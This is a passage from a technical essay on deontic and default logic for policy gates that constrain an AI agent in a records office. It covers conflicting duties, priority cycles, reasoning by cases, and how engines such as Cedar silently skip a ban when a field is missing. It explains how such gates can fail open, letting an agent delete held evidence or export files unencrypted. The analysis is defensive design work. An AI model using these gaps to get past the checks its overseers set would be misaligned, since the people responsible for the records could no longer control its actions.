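Many rule engines derive only single statements and their negations, so they cannot derive the middle row's duty to do at least one of the two things.

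The readings also differ over whether the agent has done anything wrong. On the conflict account, an agent that restores the service has broken a rule, whereas on the disjunctive account it has done everything required. Breaking the rule can trigger further duties, such as informing the investigators. The conflict account seems better for the office's log, since somebody will want to know that the evidence is gone.

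"Restore" and "preserve" conflict because of a fact about the disk, not because the sentences contradict each other. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) covers this case by defining statements as conflicting if complying with one entails violating, or not permitting, another. The definition also covers a permission that conflicts with a ban, as the office's rules 5 and 2 do over exporting a person's own record.

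It is worth checking whether two such duties really conflict before ranking them. If the agent can install the software on a spare disk, ¬(Restore ∧ Preserve) is false. Without that statement, the theory has one extension, which contains both duties.

### How a conflict can permit a deletion

On the sceptical reading, the agent has no duty to keep record 17, so deletion is weakly permitted. A default-allow gate will then run delete_record(17) and destroy the evidence, although one of the office's rules expressly forbids this. Keeping the record is also weakly permitted, and if keeping it proves wrong, the agent can still delete it later.

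*Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Mullins) asks, among other questions, whether a legal logic should derive permissions from a conflict at all. *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) shows why this matters, using the case of the rescue ship Sea Watch 3. In 2019 maritime law obliged the ship to assist migrants in distress nearby, while an Italian decree forbade it to do so in Italian contiguous waters. In Governatori's version of the case, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. The ship therefore had to leave the area if the conflict yields a weak permission not to assist, but broke no rule by staying if the conflict yields no permission.

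The paper then shows that some of the most widely used methods of non-monotonic reasoning cannot produce the weak permission. Applied to record 17, with "not" for "cannot be derived" and "weak" for weak permission, the logic program is:

```
obl(delete)     if  not obl(¬delete)
obl(¬delete)    if  not obl(delete)
weak(delete)    if  not obl(¬delete)
weak(¬delete)   if  not obl(delete)
```

The duties need their "not" conditions because a further constraint forbids any program from having both duties at once, so a program with two unconditional duties would have no model.

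**Stable semantics** gives this program two models. One contains obl(delete) and weak(delete), and the other contains obl(¬delete) and weak(¬delete). Under the sceptical reading, a conclusion holds only if it is in both models, so no conclusion holds here.

**Well-founded semantics** selects a single, cautious model in which a statement may be true, false or undefined. If either obl(delete) or obl(¬delete) were false, the other would be true. Nothing favours either choice, so the model leaves both undefined. "Not obl(¬delete)" and weak(delete) are therefore undefined too.

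**Grounded semantics** first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on. Here, the argument for obl(¬delete) attacks the argument for weak(delete), and the arguments for the two duties attack each other. Grounded semantics accepts none of these arguments because each one has an attacker.

In all three cases, then, neither the duty to keep the record nor the weak permission to delete it follows. Governatori proves this for any two applicable duties that contradict each other in this way, and infers that these semantics cannot fully model deontic reasoning, since some legal applications do draw further conclusions from an unresolved conflict.

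The gap is useful for a gate that guards deletions. The gate can check whether weak(delete) is a conclusion. Here it is not, so the gate can block the call and report a conflict. The danger arises outside the logic, if the gate's code instead checks whether O(¬Delete) is a conclusion, finds that it is not, and treats that as permission. A rule can contain the same mistake. If the office writes "purge the backups of any record that the agent has no duty to keep", and a program treats failure to derive the duty as proof that there is none, the conflict over record 17 will cause the program to purge that record's backups too.

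Another safeguard is to block any call that at least one extension forbids. Piazza and Sabatini would presumably find this natural, since they regard the credulous reading as necessary for reasoning about norms. The rule protects record 17 but fails on the broken server, where the extension with Preserve forbids the reinstallation and the extension with Restore forbids sealing the disk. The gate blocks both calls, so the agent does neither, which the disjunctive account rules out. Logic alone can contain a conflict, but the agent needs some way of choosing between the duties to act usefully.

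### Specificity and recency

Designers of multi-agent systems commonly use three maxims from law: the more specific rule takes precedence, the later rule takes precedence, or the rule of the higher authority takes precedence. Specificity works well for ordinary exceptions. A rule for approved exports of personal data overrides a rule for all exports, because the first covers only some of the cases the second covers. Specificity cannot settle the conflict over record 17. Some records have an erasure request but no hold, and others have a hold but no request, so neither rule is more specific.

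Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, go further and call specificity a red herring. Their calculus uses Reiter's default rules to work out a person's current norms from a series of statements. A duty also applies to more general actions, so someone who must help cook must cook. A ban also applies to more specific actions, so someone who may not cook may not cook vegetables. A later statement that contradicts an earlier one can block these inferences.

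In the calculus, a general duty does not conflict with a more specific ban. If the agent must report a breach but must not mail the report, it can obey both rules by using the portal. The ban appears to override the duty only because the duty never required mail.

A general ban and a more specific duty conflict, and the order in which they are given decides the result. Suppose a clerk tells the agent on Monday not to delete anything in case 40, and on Tuesday to delete the duplicates in it. The duty creates an exception to the ban. If the clerk gives the same instructions in reverse order, the ban cancels the duty, and the agent deletes nothing. A rule that favored the more specific instruction would give the same result in either order. When two statements concern exactly the same action, the later one takes precedence wherever both apply.

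This is a sensible way to interpret one person who adds exceptions or changes their mind, but it suits a rulebook less well. An office that reissues its general ban every January would cancel every exception it had made during the year. For record 17, where both rules concern the same action, the result depends on which rule the office wrote later. If that was the rule on erasure requests, the agent destroys the evidence. The method also can't order two rules that came into force together.

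*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes the successor, which is designed to limit what an AI agent does. In the main example, a woman called Karli tells the agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. Later she says that it must share her health conditions with her children. The original ban remains in force with these two exceptions. If Karli then repeated the ban, both exceptions would disappear.

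A plan runs only if the agent can show that the affected person regards it as permissible. Duties count merely as permissions here, so "you must share my health conditions" never prompts the agent to share anything. The author of the system chooses what happens when nobody has made a relevant statement. "Prohibitive closure" treats the action as forbidden and "permissive closure" treats it as permitted, much like default-deny and default-allow. Under prohibitive closure, a permission needs an explicit statement, and a ban that applies in the same situation can defeat it in two ways:

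- The ban came later and covers everything the permission covers.
- The ban covers the action in question but only part of what the permission covers. Its date is then irrelevant.

The more recent instruction therefore takes precedence only when the ban is at least as broad as the permission. Where the two merely overlap, the ban applies, whichever came later. If Karli has said that the agent may share her medical records and also that it must not upset her husband, the agent may share them unless doing so would upset him.

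The researchers built these rules into SocialBot, a dialogue agent, which gave the expected answer in all 1,536 synthetic conversations they tested, covering the different types of conflict and orders of statements. This confirms that the program, including its parsing of constrained English, implements the theory. It is weaker evidence that the theory matches what people mean, because the team wrote the expected answers and the only action was sharing preferences. In one test case, Plato forbids the bot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say." But a person in Plato's position might well have meant the juice remark as an exception. The rule favours privacy, which is probably right for this task.

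Both calculi handle the norms of one person or institution at a time. In the conflict over record 17, the two duties come from a data subject and a court, and neither was revising what the other had said.

### Priorities, weights and ties

An office can rank the two rules itself. AgenticRei and AOPL both have a construct for this, and in Horty's theory ERASE < KEEP settles the conflict just as PURGE < KEEP did. But somebody has to foresee each conflict and decide it in advance. The decision also applies to every case, including one where the hold concerns a single invoice and the erasure request concerns a stalking victim's address in the same file.

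It is tempting to generate the ranking from general maxims instead, but this can produce cycles. Suppose the office prefers the more specific rule and, where neither is more specific, the later one. It has three rules:

```
2022:  juvenile court record  →  delete
2023:  record under a hold    →  keep in place
2024:  court record           →  move to the state archive
```

Suppose a juvenile court record now comes under a hold. The 2022 rule overrides the 2024 rule because it is more specific. The 2024 rule overrides the 2023 rule because it is later, and the 2023 rule overrides the 2022 rule for the same reason. The agent can follow only one of the three rules, but whichever it follows, another rule overrides it.

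Under Horty's definitions, each of the three rules is defeated by a triggered rule of higher priority, so the only proper scenario contains no rules. The agent therefore has no duty concerning the record, not even the disjunctive duty to do one of the three things, which it would have had if the rules were unranked. Under default-allow, the gate would let it delete the record. Horty excludes cycles by requiring priorities to be transitive and forbidding a rule to outrank itself, but a priority table in a policy file may contain them. The Rego rule shown earlier for finding defeated rules would mark all three as defeated. A standard graph search finds every cycle before the policy goes into use.

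Priorities expressed as numerical weights cannot form a cycle. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) defines the best decision as the one that minimises the total weight of violated norms. Under certain conditions, this problem translates efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, for which solvers already exist. These solvers treat some constraints as mandatory and minimise the total weight of any others they violate.

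But weights add up, so several weaker obligations can together override a stronger one, which may not be what the office wants. If a hold has a weight of 10 and an erasure request has a weight of 4, the hold prevails over any single request. When three people ask for the erasure of a folder under one hold, however, keeping it carries a penalty of 12 and deleting it a penalty of 10, so the solver deletes it. To prevent this, the office has to give the hold more weight than the combined total of all the erasure requests it could ever compete with, or make the hold a fixed condition.

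Engesser and Ciabattoni also distinguish the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best one given the facts, and state conditions under which the two are the same. If the agent's list of holds is a day old, deleting record 17 may be the best decision given its beliefs but still be wrong, and no ranking of the rules can fix that error.

Some conflicting duties have equal rank. For example, two people may each be entitled to a copy of their record by five o'clock when the mail system will accept only one more message today. The disjunctive account correctly requires the agent to mail one of the copies, and the agent can choose which at random. An engine that can't derive disjunctions would derive no duty to mail either copy, so it would send neither.

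The logic represents this tie the same way as the unresolved conflict over record 17, as two opposed rules with no priority between them. But a small additional reason can break a tie. For example, if one of the two people has a court hearing tomorrow, her copy goes first. A small additional reason would not settle whether evidence matters more than erasure. An agent should therefore choose at random only where the author has marked two rules as equal, and should treat a missing priority as an open question.

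### Ranked authorities

Ranking the sources of rules takes less work than ranking the rules. If a statute outranks an office policy and the policy outranks a clerk's instruction, the office never has to compare individual rules. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble, 2004) provides a formal basis for this approach, using models that contain several normative standards. Goble distinguishes two senses of "ought", roughly what at least one standard requires and what all of them require, and allows the standards to be ranked.

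The method fails when the authorities are equal or their order is in dispute. A data protection statute and a court's preservation order both bind the office, and a clerk cannot say which ranks higher. In the Sea Watch case, an Italian tribunal ruled that maritime law prevailed over the decree, but the ruling applied only to that case, and maritime law scholars still disagreed about what the ship should have done.

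Ranking rules by authority can still give a bad answer, because a high authority also makes trivial rules. Suppose headquarters requires every server to be reinstalled weekly, and the local security officer asks the agent to leave one disk alone after a break-in. The agent must follow headquarters' rule, even though headquarters probably never considered the case. Ranking by authority works best when the higher source can let the lower one make exceptions.

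### Letting the prohibition win

Cedar follows this principle when a ban and a permission both apply, and the 2026 calculus follows it where the two partly overlap. The principle gives the cautious answer for record 17, needs no ranking, and cannot produce a cycle.

The principle that "the prohibition wins" is hard to extend to conflicts between duties, because any duty can be reworded as a ban on its opposite. For example, "delete the record on request" becomes "do not retain the record after a request". Both rules are then prohibitions, and the principle doesn't settle the conflict. It gives a definite answer only if prohibitions are defined as bans on tool calls. A gate that applies the principle this way makes the agent do nothing when in doubt.

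Doing nothing is safe when the harm comes from acting. In the Sea Watch case, however, the decree was the prohibition, and under this principle the ship would have obeyed it and left people to drown. The learning agent in the previous section had a duty to rescue and a ban on pushing, and it would have stayed off the bridge whenever the two conflicted. On the office's server, a ban on overwriting evidence would stop the reinstallation, which may be right for a minor archive but wrong for a hospital's records. The principle is therefore a reasonable default for irreversible calls, but a poor one for agents responsible for keeping something running.

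### Asking a person

The agent can also refer the conflict to someone with the authority to settle it. This is often best when the stakes are high and the rules don't settle the conflict, but the agent still needs a rule for what to do while it waits. For record 17, the interim action is easy to choose. The agent leaves the record in place, restricts access to it and asks the legal department. Keeping the record for another day may breach the erasure deadline, but the office can still delete it afterwards. On the failing server, waiting is the worst option because more service and evidence are lost every minute. The policy has to specify an interim action, a time limit and what the agent must do if nobody answers.

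The specification also has to name someone with the authority to resolve the conflict. The clerk using the agent will usually be the easiest person to reach, but has no power to lift a court's hold. If the agent asks about every conflict, people will start approving its requests without reading them, so it should resolve ties and foreseeable conflicts without asking.

If the office turns an answer into a rule, the next person may not have to answer the same question. Whoever answers should give the reason as well as the decision, and the rule should include that reason as a condition. Suppose the legal department tells the agent to keep record 17 because a trial starts next week. A rule that ranks KEEP above ERASE for every record would then be too broad.

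## When the agent knows only that one of several conditions holds

The records office keeps a restricted folder for files that contain personal data or are confidential. File 17 is in the folder, but nobody has noted which condition applies. One rule requires the agent to encrypt personal files before export, and another requires the same for confidential files. In either case, the agent should encrypt file 17 before exporting it. Reiter's default logic does not derive this duty, and a gate written in Cedar or Rego may let the agent export the file unencrypted.

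### A duty in each case but no duty overall

A logic is closed under disjunction if "if a then x" and "if b then x" together give "if a or b then x". Logicians also call this principle the OR rule, or reasoning by cases. Classical logic has it, since a → x and b → x entail (a ∨ b) → x. In default logic the office's rules and facts are:

```
PERS:  Personal     : EncryptFirst / EncryptFirst
CONF:  Confidential : EncryptFirst / EncryptFirst
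W = { Personal ∨ Confidential }
```

PERS applies only if the agent can derive the rule's prerequisite, Personal. The agent can't, because the disjunction would also be true of a confidential file without personal data. CONF fails for the same reason. No rule applies, so the only extension contains the disjunction and its logical consequences. Because there is only one extension, the credulous and sceptical readings give the same result, and neither yields a duty to encrypt.

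Delgrande, Schaub and Jackson (1993), in *Alternative Approaches to Default Logic*, illustrate the failure with Quakers and vegetarians, who are both pacifists by default. If the agent knows only that someone is one or the other, it concludes nothing about pacifism. They also give a starker example, in which one rule leads from A to B and another from ¬A to B. Suppose one of the office's rules required encryption for staff records and another required it for all other records. An agent that didn't know whether a record was a staff record would have no duty to encrypt it, even though the two rules together would cover every record.

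Horty's theory has the same gap, because the disjunction triggers neither rule.

### One of two credentials is revoked

Exceptions fail in the opposite direction, by giving the agent too much permission. Suppose it holds two credentials for an outside archive, A and B. Each is usable unless the archive has revoked it. The agent learns from a notice that the archive has revoked one of them, but not which one.

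```
USE_A:  ⊤ : UsableA ∧ ¬RevokedA / UsableA
USE_B:  ⊤ : UsableB ∧ ¬RevokedB / UsableB
W = { RevokedA ∨ RevokedB }
```

Nothing contradicts the justification of USE_A, so the agent concludes UsableA. This step assumes ¬RevokedA, but the logic doesn't add that assumption to the conclusions. If it did, RevokedB would follow and block USE_B. Instead, USE_B also applies, and the only extension contains both UsableA and UsableB.

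The example has the same form as one in Poole's *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*. Someone remembers seeing Matt with a broken arm but not which arm, and in Reiter's logic it follows that both of Matt's arms are usable. Poole calls this "definitely a bug" and considers the problem with disjunctive exceptions endemic to rules whose justification differs from their conclusion. These are the rules used to write exceptions.

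### Adding rules for the combinations

The simplest repair for file 17 is to merge the two prerequisites:

EITHER: Personal ∨ Confidential : EncryptFirst / EncryptFirst

One rule of this kind is enough, however many conditions lead to the same duty. If there are five, the rule lists all five in a disjunction, and any shorter disjunction of them that the agent learns entails the full one.

Merging is riskier when the original rules have different exceptions. Suppose the data subject's consent lifts the duty for personal files, and the owner's release lifts it for confidential ones. If EITHER replaces both rules and carries both exceptions, the data subject's consent will also lift the duty for confidential files. The office should therefore keep PERS and CONF and add EITHER beside them. As Delgrande and colleagues point out, default logic has no built-in connection between the three rules.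 If the office later amends PERS but forgets EITHER, it will get no warning of the mismatch.

When the duties differ, one merged rule is no longer enough. Suppose the agent must encrypt personal files and watermark confidential ones. If it knows only that a file is personal or confidential, the most that follows is a duty to encrypt or watermark it. Olszewski and colleagues call the general form of this inference ex-OR: from (a, x) and (b, y), derive (a ∨ b, x ∨ y). In a logic without that inference, the author has to write a rule for every combination of two or more conditions. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n conditions, and the empty set and the n single conditions need no extra rule, so the number of additions is

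2ⁿ − n − 1

That is 1 rule for two conditions, 4 for three, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. An office can leave out the combinations its sources never report, which may be most of them.

An agent can also meet the combined duty to encrypt or watermark and still break one of the original rules. For example, if it only watermarks a file that turns out to be personal, it has broken the rule that personal files must be encrypted. If the two actions are compatible, the specification can require both. This requires more than the original rules do, but an agent that does both will comply with them whichever condition holds.

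### Rewriting rules as conditionals

Delgrande and colleagues also consider a repair that needs no extra rules. It replaces each rule B : D / D by

⊤ : (B → D) / (B → D)

The agent no longer has to prove B. It adopts the whole conditional "if B then D" as long as the conditional is consistent with what it knows. For file 17 the duty now follows by ordinary logic:

1. Personal ∨ Confidential, from the folder.
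2. Personal → EncryptFirst, by default.
3. Confidential → EncryptFirst, by default.
4. EncryptFirst, from 1, 2 and 3.

But the agent can also reason backwards from a conditional. If it learns ¬EncryptFirst, perhaps because the receiving archive can't open encrypted files, it concludes ¬Personal from line 2. Another rule may then let it publish the file on the grounds that it contains no personal data. *Reasoning by cases in Default Logic* (Roos, 1998) gives a simpler example of why such inferences are unwelcome. If John may not drive, we shouldn't conclude that he is drunk, because he might not have a licence.

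The office's rules on erasure requests and litigation holds show how serious this problem can be. Rewritten as conditionals, they are ErasureRequest → Delete and Hold → ¬Delete. Suppose the agent knows only that someone has asked for the erasure of record 17. It adopts both conditionals and derives Delete. From Delete and the second conditional it then derives ¬Hold, so it concludes from the request alone that no court has ordered the office to keep the record.

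Delgrande and colleagues block the backward step with a method that amounts to writing the rule as ⊤ : D / (B → D). The agent adopts the conditional only if D itself is consistent with its conclusions. It still derives the duty for file 17, but if it knows ¬EncryptFirst, it no longer infers anything about personal data. In the case of the erasure request, once Delete follows, ¬Delete is no longer consistent, so the agent can't adopt the conditional about holds and infers nothing about them.

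Some of the problem remains when the agent knows nothing about a record. Both conditionals are then acceptable, and together they entail that the record doesn't have both an erasure request and a hold. The agent drops this conclusion if it learns that the record has both, but a program that reads the conclusion before then might skip a check for conflicts.

### Splitting the facts into cases

Another approach changes the facts instead of the rules. In disjunctive default logic, which Antoniou credits to Gelfond and colleagues (1991), an author can write "Personal | Confidential" in place of the ordinary disjunction. Each extension must then contain one of the two statements. For file 17, one extension contains Personal, so PERS applies, and the other contains Confidential, so CONF applies. Both extensions therefore contain EncryptFirst, and the duty holds on the sceptical reading.

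The same notation corrects the credentials example. In one extension, the archive has revoked credential A and only B is usable. In the other, it has revoked B and only A is usable, so neither credential is usable in both.

Answer set programming splits cases in much the same way:

```
personal(17)     :- not confidential(17).
confidential(17) :- not personal(17).
encrypt_first(F) :- personal(F).
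encrypt_first(F) :- confidential(F).
```

The first two lines produce two answer sets, and both contain encrypt_first(17). This is convenient for an office that uses AOPL, the policy language that translates into such programs, because compliance in AOPL already depends on what holds in every answer set.

Both methods leave out the case in which file 17 is personal *and* confidential. Extensions in disjunctive default logic are as small as possible, and one of the two statements is enough to satisfy the disjunction. In the program, each fact requires the absence of the other. Suppose the office also forbids any export of files that are both. No answer set contains that ban, so an agent could encrypt file 17 and send it out without ever having considered the worst case. Most answer-set systems have a construct for "at least one of these", which adds the third case:

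```
1 { personal(17) ; confidential(17) }.
```

Ten uncertain files with three cases each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 answer sets, but solvers can often find what the sets have in common without listing them all. The agent must use the sceptical reading, because under the credulous one it could treat file 17 as merely confidential whenever that helped with its task.

### Requiring assumptions to be consistent with each other

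The logic classified the credentials as usable because it checked ¬RevokedA and ¬RevokedB separately. Delgrande and colleagues' constrained default logic checks them together. It keeps two sets, E for the conclusions and C for the conclusions plus every assumption behind them. A rule applies only if its prerequisite is in E and its justification and conclusion are jointly consistent with C.

After USE_A, C contains UsableA and ¬RevokedA. The notice then gives RevokedB, which contradicts the justification of USE_B. There are now two extensions:

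| Rule applied | E contains | C also contains |
|---|---|---|
| USE_A | UsableA | ¬RevokedA, RevokedB |
| USE_B | UsableB | ¬RevokedB, RevokedA |

On the sceptical reading, at least one credential is usable, but the agent can't rely on either. That is the right answer.

Rule writers can often get the same result without changing the logic. They write each exception as a strict fact, RevokedA → ¬UsableA, and reduce the rule to ⊤ : UsableA / UsableA. UsableA then entails ¬RevokedA and therefore RevokedB, which makes B unusable. Delgrande and colleagues prove that constrained and ordinary extensions coincide for normal rules like this one.

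Requiring joint consistency makes some of the office's useful rules unusable. One is the earlier rule File : Personal, ¬Personal / AskOfficer. Its two justifications contradict each other, so it can never apply, and the agent would never ask the officer about an unclassified file. Antoniou's example is a traveller who packs a sweater if the weather may be bad and a swimsuit if it may be good. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather should pack both. Reiter's logic allows this, but under joint consistency the traveller has to choose. Precautions often have contradictory justifications, because they are meant to cover possibilities that can't all be true.

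The approach also becomes less helpful as the number of alternatives grows. If the archive has revoked one of a hundred credentials, there are a hundred extensions, and each credential is usable in 99 of them. The agent may use none of the credentials on the sceptical reading, but any of them, including the revoked one, on the credulous reading. Poole gives a legal example in which everyone is innocent by default but someone must have committed the crime, so a sceptical reasoner can't conclude that anyone is innocent, even the judge.

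Poole proves that no system of defaults avoids this kind of trouble altogether. Four properties seem reasonable:

- If the system knows only that a thing meets a default's condition, it draws the default's conclusion.
- If it concludes x and concludes y, it concludes x ∧ y.
- It accepts disjunctive facts and any defaults that don't directly conflict.
- It never concludes anything it knows to be false.

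Suppose incoming files are by default complete, by default legible and by default correctly dated, but the office knows that every file fails at least one of these conditions. The system applies each default to a new file separately, then combines the results to conclude that the file meets all three conditions, which is known to be false. The sceptical reading avoids this by giving up the property about single defaults, and the credulous reading by giving up the one about combining conclusions.

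Joint consistency does not solve the file 17 example, because the agent still has to prove a prerequisite before a rule applies. Delgrande and colleagues therefore combine joint consistency with the rewriting of rules into conditionals. The combined system handles both examples and always has an extension. If a conclusion holds in all extensions, adding it to the facts changes nothing, so a gate can store such conclusions safely. Reiter's logic lacks this guarantee. An author can also test whether a rule will ever apply, without computing any extension, by checking whether its justification and conclusion are consistent with the facts.

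### Simple-minded and basic output

Input/output logic, which writes a duty as a pair (a, x), makes the difference visible in two formulas. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from *simple-minded output*:

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

A is the set of facts, and Cn(A) is everything that follows from it. G(…) collects the duties whose conditions appear in the set it receives, and the outer Cn adds whatever follows from those duties. For file 17,

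- G = {(personal, encrypt), (confidential, encrypt)}
- A = {personal ∨ confidential}

Cn(A) contains neither "personal" nor "confidential", so G(Cn(A)) is empty and the output, Cn(∅), contains only tautologies. Reiter's logic fails in the same way.

*Basic output* checks every way of completing the facts first:

out₂(G, A) = ⋂ {Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}

A complete set is either a maximal consistent set, which contains either φ or ¬φ for every formula φ, or the set of all formulas. The intersection ⋂ keeps only what is in the output for every V.

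| V contains | G(V) |
|---|---|
| personal, ¬confidential | encrypt |
| ¬personal, confidential | encrypt |
| personal, confidential | encrypt |
| every formula | encrypt |

Every complete set that contains the disjunction also contains at least one of the two conditions, so "encrypt" is in the output each time and the agent is obliged to encrypt. Basic output also covers the case in which the file meets both conditions, which the answer-set program with "not" leaves out.

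In *Sing and Dance!*, Parent and van der Torre use the same reasoning to prove the OR rule in a related system. Suppose x is in the output for both a and b. A complete set that contains a ∨ b must contain a or b, and either one yields x. The office also needs no separate rules for combinations of conditions. If personal files require encryption and confidential files require a watermark, basic output for a file known only to be personal or confidential contains "encrypt or watermark". With five conditions, the outputs for all 26 combinations of two or more follow in the same way.

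Basic output doesn't reason backwards from "not encrypted" to "not personal" either. If the input is ¬encrypt, some complete sets contain neither "personal" nor "confidential" and trigger no duty, so the output never contains ¬personal. This depends on keeping the inputs out of the output. Makinson and van der Torre show that if basic output also returns its inputs, it becomes equivalent to classical logic with every pair (a, x) read as a → x, which allows the backward inference again.

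The plain version has no exceptions, because every duty that holds under a still holds under a ∧ b. Adding a consistency check introduces some, but with the OR rule, the result can depend on where the check takes place. For example, the duty (¬encrypted, encrypted) requires the agent to encrypt any unencrypted file, and the duty (medical, encrypted) requires it to encrypt any medical file. The OR rule combines these into a duty to encrypt any file that is unencrypted or medical. This combined duty is consistent with its condition, since the file could be medical and encrypted. But the first duty's condition contradicts its conclusion, so a program that checks every step rejects the derivation, while one that checks only the final result accepts it. Makinson and van der Torre report that for systems without the OR rule, the two methods always give the same result. Olszewski and colleagues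 have since defined a system that combines reasoning by cases with a built-in consistency check, using ex-OR in place of the simpler OR rule.

### When reasoning by cases gives the wrong answer

Neufeld and Horton (1989), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, do not consider the failure in Reiter's logic a defect. They read "a's are typically x" as a statement about probability, under which being an a must at least make x more likely. They construct a case where each of two conditions makes x more likely but their disjunction makes it less likely.

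The same three science students attend two classes. Each class also has two arts students who are not in the other class. A fourth science student attends neither class.

| Group | Science | Arts | Share studying science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Class 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Class 2 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Class 1 or class 2 | 3 | 4 | 43% |

A student known to be in class 1 probably studies science, as does a student known to be in class 2, but a student known only to be in one of the two probably does not. With enough classes, the share of science students can be nearly 100% in each class and nearly 0% overall. Suppose 81 classes share the same nine science students, and each also has one arts student of its own. Every class is then 90% science, but only 9 of the 90 students overall, or 10%, study science.

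Neufeld and Horton connect this to Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. They cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where admissions within each college could be fair even though campus-wide figures suggested women needed higher marks. They also prove that the inference is safe when the conditions are mutually exclusive. The problem arises because the conditions overlap, so the same science students are counted towards both classes.

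An agent could easily encounter such an overlap. Suppose two scanners look for personal data. Both find the same three personal files, and each also wrongly flags two public files that the other does not. Most of the files each scanner flags are personal, but most of the files on the combined list are not. How the agent learned the disjunction matters too. Neufeld and Horton imagine a group of students from the two classes who jointly complain that the courses are too technical. A member of that group is probably an arts student.

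This objection is strong against reasoning by cases about what is typically true, but weak against reasoning by cases about duties. The rule that the agent must encrypt personal files applies to each such file and isn't a generalization about most of them. If file 17 is personal or confidential and no exception applies in either case, some rule requires the agent to encrypt it, whatever the proportions in the folder. An office would therefore do well to apply the OR rule to obligations and to be more careful with presumptions of fact, such as the presumption that a record in an active lawsuit is under a hold.

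Roos accepts reasoning by cases but argues that earlier proposals only added the conclusions that follow in every case, without removing those that fail in some case. In the main example, John has injured Peter. By default, anyone who injures another person must be punished unless they acted in self-defence, and someone dragged into a fight acts in self-defence. A reliable witness says that either John or Paul was dragged into the fight. In Reiter's logic, the agent can't derive that it was John, so it applies no exception and concludes that John must be punished.

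The same problem can lead the office to make a mistake it can't undo. Records 17 and 18 have both expired. One of them is evidence covered by a court order, but the case number on the order is ambiguous, so the agent can't tell which. The rule for each record is Expired : Delete ∧ ¬Hold / Delete. The logic checks the two assumptions separately, as it did with the credentials, so the agent gets a duty to delete both records, including the one the order covers.

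Roos treats every informative disjunction as a set of possible extensions. John must be punished in one extension but not in the other, so the agent draws neither conclusion. In the office example, the agent has no duty to delete either record. Some researchers disagreed when Roos discussed this approach at a workshop in 1995. If told that a bird is either a penguin or an eagle, they would still conclude that it flies, because penguins are the more exceptional of the two. That may be reasonable for birds, but an agent shouldn't delete evidence just because holds are rare.

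The method must limit which disjunctions it splits into cases. "Record 17 is under a hold or it is not" is always true, and splitting on it would block every deletion. Roos therefore excludes tautologies and any disjunction that merely weakens something already known. An author must also avoid writing strict facts as disjunctions. "Every medical record is personal" is classically equivalent to "a record is not medical or it is personal", but in Roos's system the disjunctive form would create two cases.

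The change can also remove extensions. Suppose the office presumes that an unclassified file is sensitive in one way or another:

File : ¬Personal, ¬Confidential / Personal ∨ Confidential

This has one extension in Reiter's logic, which contains the disjunction. It has no extension in Roos's logic, because each case contradicts one of the rule's two justifications.

### Gates that store only single facts

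Most of these repairs assume that the agent's knowledge can contain a disjunction, but the data behind a typical gate can't. A database has one field for "personal" and another for "confidential", each of which is true, false or empty. If the agent learns that file 17 is one or the other, it has nowhere to record this, so both fields stay empty. Many engines treat an empty field as false, and therefore treat the file as neither personal nor confidential.

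Antoniou shows how to write this convention, the closed-world assumption, as the default ⊤ : ¬w / ¬w for each single fact w. In full default logic, the convention causes no problem for file 17 if the disjunction is among the facts. Assuming ¬Personal yields Confidential, and assuming ¬Confidential yields Personal, so there are two extensions, and both contain the duty to encrypt. The problem arises when the convention is applied after the disjunction has been lost.

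AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial gate of this type that uses Cedar rules. According to AWS, the only context these rules can use is the call's input parameters, each of which has a fixed type such as string or Boolean. A Boolean parameter called "personal" has no value for "unknown", but a string parameter can include one, or even the value "personal or confidential", which represents the disjunction as a single fact. However, the model fills in these parameters, so a rule that uses them depends on the model to report its uncertainty.

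Cedar doesn't treat a missing field as false but skips the whole rule, as it did with the missing approval earlier. The effect is worse for a ban that merges two conditions:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export_file", resource)
when   { resource.personal || resource.confidential }
unless { resource.encrypted };
```

Suppose file 18 is marked confidential but has no "personal" field. Cedar evaluates the left side of || first, gets an error because the field is missing, and skips the whole ban, even though the right side is true. Two separate bans would have stopped the export. Merging the prerequisites is the simplest repair in default logic, but it makes this policy less safe.

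The blog One Cloud Please describes the same failure in a network policy. A rule forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless the field viaAdminNetwork is true. The rule's author expected the application to set the field to "false" when a call comes from another network, but the application omits it. The ban then does not apply, and the general permission allows the call.

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine returns its decision with a list of every rule that failed during evaluation and the error for each. An application can refuse a call that Cedar allowed when a ban is on that list, but only if it is written to check for this.

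Checking the policy in advance helps only if the data match their description. Cedar validates policies separately from making decisions, and its validator assumes that every field the office has declared as required will be present. If a tool omits one, a ban that passed validation fails, and Cedar ignores the ban. The validator also can't detect that a file is missing from the data.

Cerbos, another engine, instead treats an expression that fails on a missing field as false. When a user complained on its community forum that missing fields made conditions fail silently, the advice was to list the alternatives as separate expressions under "any". That would protect file 18, because "confidential" alone satisfies the condition, but not file 17, where both fields are empty.

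Whether a missing fact is dangerous depends on its place in the rule. The table compares Cedar with Rego, where "unless" becomes "not":

| The missing fact is | Example | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| the condition of a grant | permit if cleared | no grant | no grant |
| an exception to a grant | permit unless personal | grant applies | no grant |
| the condition of a ban | forbid if personal | no ban | no ban |
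| an exception to a ban | forbid unless approved | ban applies | no ban |

In Cedar a missing fact always removes the rule that needs it. This is cautious for grants and reckless for bans. An author could put all the conditions into the grants, but then any colleague who adds a broader grant will bypass them. It is safer to write the ban so that only positive knowledge lifts it:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export_file", resource)
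unless {
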